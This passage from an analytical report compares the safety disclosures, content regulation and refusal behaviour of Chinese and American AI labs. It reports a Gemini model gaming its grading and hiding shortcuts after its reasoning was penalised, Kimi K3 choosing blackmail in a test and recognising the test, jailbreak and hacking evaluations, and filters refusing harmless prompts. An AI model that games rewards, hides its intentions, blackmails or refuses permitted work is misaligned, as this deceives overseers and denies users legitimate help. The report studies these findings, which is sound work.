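Peer review explains at least part of this openness. The first version of the paper, released in January 2025, had no such evaluation. *Nature*'s news team reported that DeepSeek added details on safety and on its training data in response to the referees. Peer review thus led a Chinese lab to publish more about safety, regardless of its founder's background. Moonshot and ByteDance publish most of their technical reports without journal review, so they face less pressure to do the same.

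### What Google, Meta and Microsoft publish

K2's red-teaming and R1's safety report mainly cover whether the model refuses harmful requests. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm if it tried, for example by helping a novice with a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals and keep the abilities.

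Google publishes its capability results in reports tied to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and for each it sets a capability level at which Google must consider stronger protection. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and got assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research.

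Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, shows that this testing now covers more than refusals. Google set up situations that might lead the model to sabotage safety monitoring, and the model did not. In rare cases during training, though, it tried to game its grading.

Google also reported that it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning in one training run. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

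DeepSeek did the opposite with R1, whose safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. That may have made R1's reasoning safer to show to users, at the risk of teaching it to hide its intentions. OpenAI warned against penalising a model's reasoning in March 2025, after an experiment in which a model penalised for planning to cheat learned to hide its plans and kept cheating. Any written ByteDance rule against such penalties would be stronger evidence of Wu's influence if it predated that warning.

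Meta and Microsoft both published frameworks in February 2025. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and commits the company to stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta can't reduce. Microsoft's also covers advanced autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long, complex tasks alone.

The next table compares Google's practice with the safety tests in three Chinese documents. The Seed2.0 column covers only the evaluation framework and main results.

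| Published element | Google, for Gemini | *Kimi K2* | *Seed2.0 Model Card* | DeepSeek's R1 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or red-teaming results | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparison with American models on safety | Yes, with earlier Gemini models | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Named outside safety testers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | Yes | No | No | No |

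The gap is weak evidence about Yang, because neither Google nor Facebook had anything like this when he was an intern. It is stronger evidence about Wu, because Google published its first framework nine months before he joined ByteDance. If he had brought Google's reporting habits with him, Seed2.0's main results, published a year after he arrived, should have included some capability tests.

Their absence is fairly good evidence that he didn't change what ByteDance publishes, at least in his first year, though he may have changed what it tests. ByteDance's lawyers and executives also have a say in publication, and admitting that a model could help with weapons would be risky for a company already under suspicion in Washington. Seed's new safety department could start publishing results of this kind.

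### Commitments and grades

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below thresholds they had set. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu, now Z.ai. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Moonshot and ByteDance did not sign.

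The leaders of Z.ai and MiniMax trained in China. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, counts as a returnee because he has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google. A background in America was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for signing. The companies that signed were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025, but the evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks that December, and none was Chinese.

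In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more transparent. A company could keep all of these promises without testing its models for dangerous capabilities, and they don't include the Seoul promise to hold back a model that crosses a risk threshold.

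The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai and DeepSeek had received an F that July. The index did not grade Moonshot or ByteDance, so it can't show whether returnee-led labs do better. Working at an American company isn't necessarily training in good safety practice, as Meta's D shows.

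The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a company that tests carefully but says little about it. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek evaluates its models internally for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. Chinese developers also have to give regulators safety assessments that the public doesn't see.

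Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, follows this work in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports. The 2025 edition found that Chinese research on frontier AI safety had grown quickly, but few leading developers published tests for the most serious risks. Concordia has since begun running such tests itself, on Chinese and foreign models.

It also helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, write a frontier risk framework in July 2025. Moonshot and ByteDance have not published one. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is a returnee who has a doctorate from the University of Colorado and spent years at IBM. He can't have learned the practice at IBM, because he left in 2017, six years before any company had such a framework.

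### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the technical report, *Kimi K3*, on 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already tested the model together for a dangerous capability, hacking, and CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on 23 July.

In the first test, ExploitBench, K3 had to build a working attack for each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

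The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models finished it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%.

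The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Real networks would be harder to attack, since the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. This is the assessment's most direct finding about alignment, but it can't be used to compare K3 with American models, because the institutes switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. It also doesn't show how K3 handles requests about weapons or fraud. K3's hosting arrangements also limited the institutes to a small set of cyber tests.

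Moonshot later acted on the same risk by removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights in October. It is unclear from the company's public statements whether the assessment prompted this. The timing is consistent with that, but American officials had also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models that summer, so it had other reasons to appear careful. Either explanation seems more likely than Yang having drawn on something he learned in Pittsburgh a decade ago.

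### Hiring

Job advertisements might show that Chinese labs were building large safety teams before their technical reports did. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. It sorts the labs' interests into areas such as coding, robotics, voice and companion chatbots, but has no category for safety and doesn't count safety jobs, so it doesn't show whether these companies were hiring red-teamers. Even a lack of such advertisements wouldn't show that a company had no red-teamers, because it may already have a team, as Epoch AI points out about product areas.

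The study helps show how testing habits could reach these labs. The Chinese companies' job advertisements asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at four leading American labs. Part of the difference comes from counting advertisements with no stated requirement as zero, but among those that give a figure, the averages are still 3.4 and 5.5. Nearly a fifth of the open engineering jobs in China were for students and new graduates.

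Someone hired straight from a Chinese university has never attended a release review at Google or watched an outside tester break a model. Such recruits will learn how to test models from their managers and from published papers. A returnee leader can therefore shape their lab's habits more easily than those of a company full of experienced staff, but so can a home-trained leader with strong views on safety.

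A lab without a returnee in charge can also look for experience abroad. MiniMax, whose founder trained in China, was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco. It can recruit people there who have worked on safety testing at OpenAI or Anthropic much more recently than Yang worked at Google.

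## What the models refuse, and which rules require it

Every company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to follow the same content rules, wherever its founder studied. A refusal that those rules require is therefore no evidence of a leader's influence, so refusals that go beyond the rules are more useful for studying it.

### The Chinese rules

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. The Measures ban content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism, among other things. A company must also assess and register any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a researcher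 abroad can run Kimi's weights without registering.

The detailed tests are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A company registering a chatbot should assess it against this document and submit a report, which the company's legal representative has to sign. A national standard with the same tests, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

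| Test | Smallest question bank | Fewest questions tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Safety of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |

Suppose a company writes 500 questions its chatbot should refuse and 500 it should answer. If the company tests the chatbot on all of them, the chatbot must refuse at least 475 of the first set and at most 25 of the second. If the company tests a random 300 from each set, the limits are 285 and 15.

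The company writes the questions itself, and a chatbot can pass while failing every question on one topic. The first bank needs at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks. A chatbot that answered all 20 questions on ethnic hatred but refused the other 480 would score 96% and pass. The second bank needs at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, one of which is China's political system. A chatbot could refuse all 20 of those and still pass if it refused no more than five of the other questions.

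Still, regulators want chatbots to discuss some political topics. The second bank also covers China's history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", and the company has to show that its chatbot will discuss them. Giving the official view is safe because it counts as an answer and contains no forbidden opinion.

These rules give labs much more specific instructions about separatism than about chemical weapons. The 17 risks in the first bank are eight violations of "socialist core values", including separatism, and nine kinds of discrimination. None mentions chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking, though terrorism and a general item on illegal content could cover some such requests. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for models that write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, which it treated as long-term risks. That warning was in a chapter of general provisions that the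 2025 standard does not have.

The 2025 standard also applies to training. It makes safety one of the main measures of a model's output and suggests fine-tuning on safety examples. The people who label those examples need training in the relevant laws, and someone else must check every label. A leader's influence would be most visible in the instructions to raters, but the state has already decided part of what those instructions cover on safety.

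The standard defines a model's output as the text before any further processing, so a company can't rely on filtering or editing the answers afterwards to pass the 90% test. This is probably one reason some political caution remains in the weights that people download abroad.

It is less clear how strictly anyone enforces these rules. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, and the limits of 95% and 5% are in an appendix marked "for reference", though in 2024 they were in the main text. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that its stricter parts can be enforced while Chinese companies compete fiercely. But a company that wants to register a chatbot has a strong reason to meet the limits.

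Much of the list of banned content predates chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the draft generally followed China's 2020 rules for online content. ByteDance had therefore been applying similar rules to videos and news for years before it built Doubao.

DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, Z.ai helped draft the 2024 document, and Alibaba's cloud business worked on both. Neither list of drafters includes Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent. Leaders who trained in China may have closer ties to the standards bodies, but all six companies have to pass the same tests.

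### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the weights, the system prompt or the provider filter. The system prompt is text that the company puts before every conversation, usually without showing it to the user. It might include "You are Kimi" or "Do not discuss elections". Someone who runs the weights on their own server can delete the system prompt, but would have to retrain the model to remove a refusal that is in the weights.

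A test of the public app measures all three together. A test through the API, the connection that programmers use, normally leaves out the app's system prompt but may include a filter.

In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but K2.6 answered all 20 when he sent them through a reseller. The rejections therefore came from a filter on Moonshot's API rather than from the model's weights.

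Eight of the 20 were about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two were about Ralph Lauren, which had told investors about disruption from the Hong Kong protests. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those were probably false positives.

DeepSeek's API also rejected questions about Moutai, and Z.ai's rejected questions about Ralph Lauren. These two labs with home-trained leaders evidently filter for similar things to Moonshot. Together, the Chinese models refused only 0.08% of Spörer's questions in the final data, but that rate may not apply to ordinary political questions, since most people don't raise politics with a chatbot by asking about a company's accounts.

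DeepSeek's political caution comes from the model itself as well as its filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers. For 12 topics, or 1.9%, the API returned an error or an empty reply, which looks like a filter. For another 72, the reasoning mentioned the subject of the question but the answer left it out. A filter that blocks whole replies wouldn't do that, so the model had probably learned to leave things out during training, whether or not DeepSeek intended this. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. However, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a model the American startup CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash did not inherit the censorship.

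### Political questions

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In its tests, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, although Moonshot's founder trained in Pittsburgh and DeepSeek's in Hangzhou.

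The score is the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. If a question has four talking points and the answer repeats one, that answer scores 25%. A result of 26% could mean that most answers lean slightly towards the party or that about a quarter of them repeat its whole position. CAISI describes this as censorship, but a model that refused every question would presumably score close to zero, because a refusal repeats no talking points.

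CAISI also has a political role. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and it tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". This political role is a reason to be cautious about CAISI's comparisons between Chinese and American models. It matters less when comparing Kimi with DeepSeek, since CAISI had no obvious reason to favour either.

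The result also dates from late 2025, and Moonshot has since released several newer models. CAISI added questions after its first DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered five areas of capability but not censorship.

The best recent comparison of actual refusals is in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request came in several versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often each model refused in English, with 72 requests per setting.

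| Model | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| Four American models together | 22.9% | 0.0% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on running a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities. Only the place changed, so general caution about petitions can't explain the difference.

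Refusals didn't follow the leaders' backgrounds. Doubao was the strictest Chinese model and Qwen the most willing to help, yet each comes from a company whose research leader worked in America. DeepSeek falls between them, and it refused only four more requests about China than Kimi.

The Chinese models also refused requests that would mobilise others more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (59.7% versus 32.6%). This was true even when the activity supported the government (53.7% versus 23.6%). A company worried only about criticism of the party would have little reason to block a rally supporting it, but China's registration rules apply specifically to services that could mobilise people. Earlier research on Chinese social media also found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism.

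Regulation is therefore a better explanation than anything the leaders learned abroad, but Liu and colleagues can't prove that it caused the refusals. American models also refused requests about China more often than the same requests about other countries. Their developers may have been thinking of the risks to protesters in China, or the models may have learned from text that treats Chinese politics as delicate. The study also counted blocks by provider filters as refusals, so its rates don't show how much of the caution is in the models' weights.

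The models avoid questions differently in Chinese and English. They deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese, for example by suggesting official channels, and in 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and those about other countries was also much smaller in Chinese. Counting refusals alone would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. This fits both CAISI's finding that K2 Thinking repeated more talking points in Chinese and a standard that limits refusals.

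Results from other tests differ on whether the language of the prompt matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of more than 100 prompts on DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie, with nearly identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. DeepSeek refused most often and most bluntly, while the other two gave longer answers that were sometimes misleading. For a reader who wants the truth, a refusal may be better than a misleading answer, though it would make DeepSeek look worse in a comparison of refusal rates.

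To measure both problems, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17% to 41% of their answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Chinese chatbots declined to answer its questions 24% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Western ones, as Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test* reports.

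Not every Chinese model is this guarded. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the answer began with "Yes". Z.ai has to follow the same rules as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the rules don't fully determine what a model tells a tester abroad. Z.ai may rely more on a filter in its Chinese app, or it may have trained the model on an American model's answers.

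On ordinary material, which subjects a model refuses is more revealing than how often it refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used content based on Wikipedia articles and found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.6% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's refusals included political animosity and political debate, while DeepSeek's included the persecution of intellectuals in China. But even the subject isn't a reliable sign of where a refusal comes from, because an emulation of ChatGPT in the same study also refused some content on the one-child policy and China's anti-corruption purge.

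### Dangerous requests

The most detailed public figures on how a returnee-led lab's model handles dangerous requests are in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which Agarwal's organisation, Anzen Research, published on 10 August. The audit used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with unsafe ones. A typical harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program.

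K3 refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts and 86.5% of the unsafe ones when run from the downloaded weights. Moonshot's hosted service blocked 70% of the harmless prompts and 98% of the unsafe ones. The next table applies these rates to 500 prompts of each kind for comparison with the limits in the Chinese standard.

| Setting | Harmless prompts refused, of 500 | Unsafe prompts refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
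| Limits in the standard | At most 25 | At least 475 |
| K3's weights | 20 | About 433 |
| K3 hosted by Moonshot | 350 | 490 |

K3 would fail at least one of the two limits in each setting. The weights let through too many unsafe prompts, and the hosted service blocked far too many harmless ones. This doesn't show that Moonshot breaks Chinese rules, because XSTest is not the standard's question bank. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately confusing, while the standard's are about subjects like geography and customs. Moonshot may also use a different filter in its Chinese app.

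The two settings differed in reasoning as well as filtering. Agarwal ran the weights with K3's reasoning off, on servers belonging to Together, an American hosting company, while Moonshot's service had reasoning on. More than half of the harmless prompts sent to Moonshot's service got an empty reply, so the filter must have caused most of the over-refusal. The smaller rise for unsafe prompts, from 86.5% to 98%, could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

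Other results in the audit suggest that reasoning may matter a lot. In a test from Anthropic that gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone, K3 did so in 4% of runs in Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% of runs on the weights. Its honesty score was 0.94 in the service and 0.51 on the weights. An ordinary keyword filter wouldn't make a model more honest, so the reasoning is a plausible cause, though the audit can't separate its effect from that of a filter.

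In all 100 sampled runs, K3's reasoning identified the situation as a test, and in 53 it mentioned Anthropic. K3 may have behaved well in the blackmail test partly because of exposure to published work on that test. American safety research can affect a Chinese model in this way even if nobody at the lab has worked in America.

One person carried out the audit, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. A rate of 86.5% isn't possible with the 250 unsafe prompts that its methods section seems to describe, though it is possible with the 200 in the standard version of XSTest. An appendix also gives XSTest figures for K3 that are quite different from the main results, at 44.177 for unsafe prompts and 98.000 for safe ones. Moonshot had not replied to the audit when it was published. The finding that the hosted service blocks much more than the weights is probably sound, because the gap for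 harmless prompts is so large, but the exact rates need a second test.

The audit also included StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests on which a lower score means a safer model. K3 scored 0.048, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.032 and GPT-4o 0.053, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203. The returnee-led and home-trained labs again scored close together, and neither looked worse than the American companies. Claude's score is surprisingly poor for a model from a company known for safety, which is a reason not to read much into small differences on this test.

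These scores look much better for DeepSeek than CAISI's 2025 result, in which R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while American models complied with 8%. CAISI tested an older model and disguised its requests to get past the safety training.

It is less clear how Doubao and Qwen treat this kind of request. Liu and colleagues compared 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections or planning a coup, with 58 similarly severe requests on other subjects. The gap in refusals between the four Chinese and four American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. But randomly assigning the eight models to the two countries would produce a difference at least that large about 24% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Apart from their special treatment of activity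 in China, the Chinese models may well be no more cautious about this kind of political harm than about other harm.

Labs with home-trained leaders also differ from one another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested models on risky questions in Chinese. Refusals made up a larger share of MiniMax-M2.5's safe answers than of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Both companies have founders who trained in China, so a leader's education can't account for the difference.

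### Comparison with Google's and Meta's policies

Google and Meta both publish lists of what their models should not produce, Google in its guidelines for the Gemini app and Meta in the hazard list for Llama Guard 3, a filter model it released in 2024. Many items, including hatred and sexual content, overlap with the Chinese standard, so a refusal on those subjects is weak evidence of which rules it came from. The lists differ more on the requests below.

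| Request | Chinese standard's refusal questions | Google's Gemini guidelines | Meta's Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organise a lawful petition in China | Possibly, as a threat to social stability | No | No |
| Insult people for their occupation | Yes, as discrimination | Not named | Not named |
| Help make a biological weapon | Only under broader items, such as terrorism | Yes, under dangerous activities | Yes, by name |
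| Explain a method of suicide | Not among the 17 risks | Yes | Yes |

On petitions, the Chinese models clearly follow the Chinese pattern. Doubao is the most interesting case because Wu Yonghui came from Google. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the four American models that refused none of the requests set abroad, while Doubao refused 61% of them. If Wu brought Google's views on political requests to ByteDance, they haven't had much effect on Doubao. ByteDance has spent years moderating videos under Chinese rules and may find it safer to block anything that looks like mobilisation, wherever it takes place.

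Google has been cautious about politics too. In 2024, while Wu was still there, Gemini declined many questions about elections and suggested a Google search instead. Kimi does something a little similar when it sends would-be petitioners to official channels, but that has an obvious local explanation, and Yang had left Google five years before Gemini's refusals.

Chinese and American practice match most closely on biology. Agarwal tested the models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93% of the biology questions, and Anthropic's filter blocked 59% of them (757 of 1,273) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 87% correctly and GPT-4o 85%, so neither can have had many blocked.

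The Chinese standard doesn't specifically require such a filter, and here a returnee-led lab differs from a home-trained one. But the founders' careers probably don't explain the difference. None of them worked at Anthropic, and such filters are much newer than Yang's internships. Anthropic publicly described its own filters for such weapons in 2025. Moonshot also had a new reason for caution in the summer of 2026, when American and British officials were testing K3 and publishing what it could do. Or the filter may just be crude, since it also blocked most of the harmless XSTest prompts.

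Companies in both countries also cut off users who make forbidden requests. TC260's 2024 document called for measures such as suspending a user after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, and the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after he used its models in his biology tests. If Moonshot suspended someone for the same reason, it could be following a Chinese rule, copying an American company or protecting itself.
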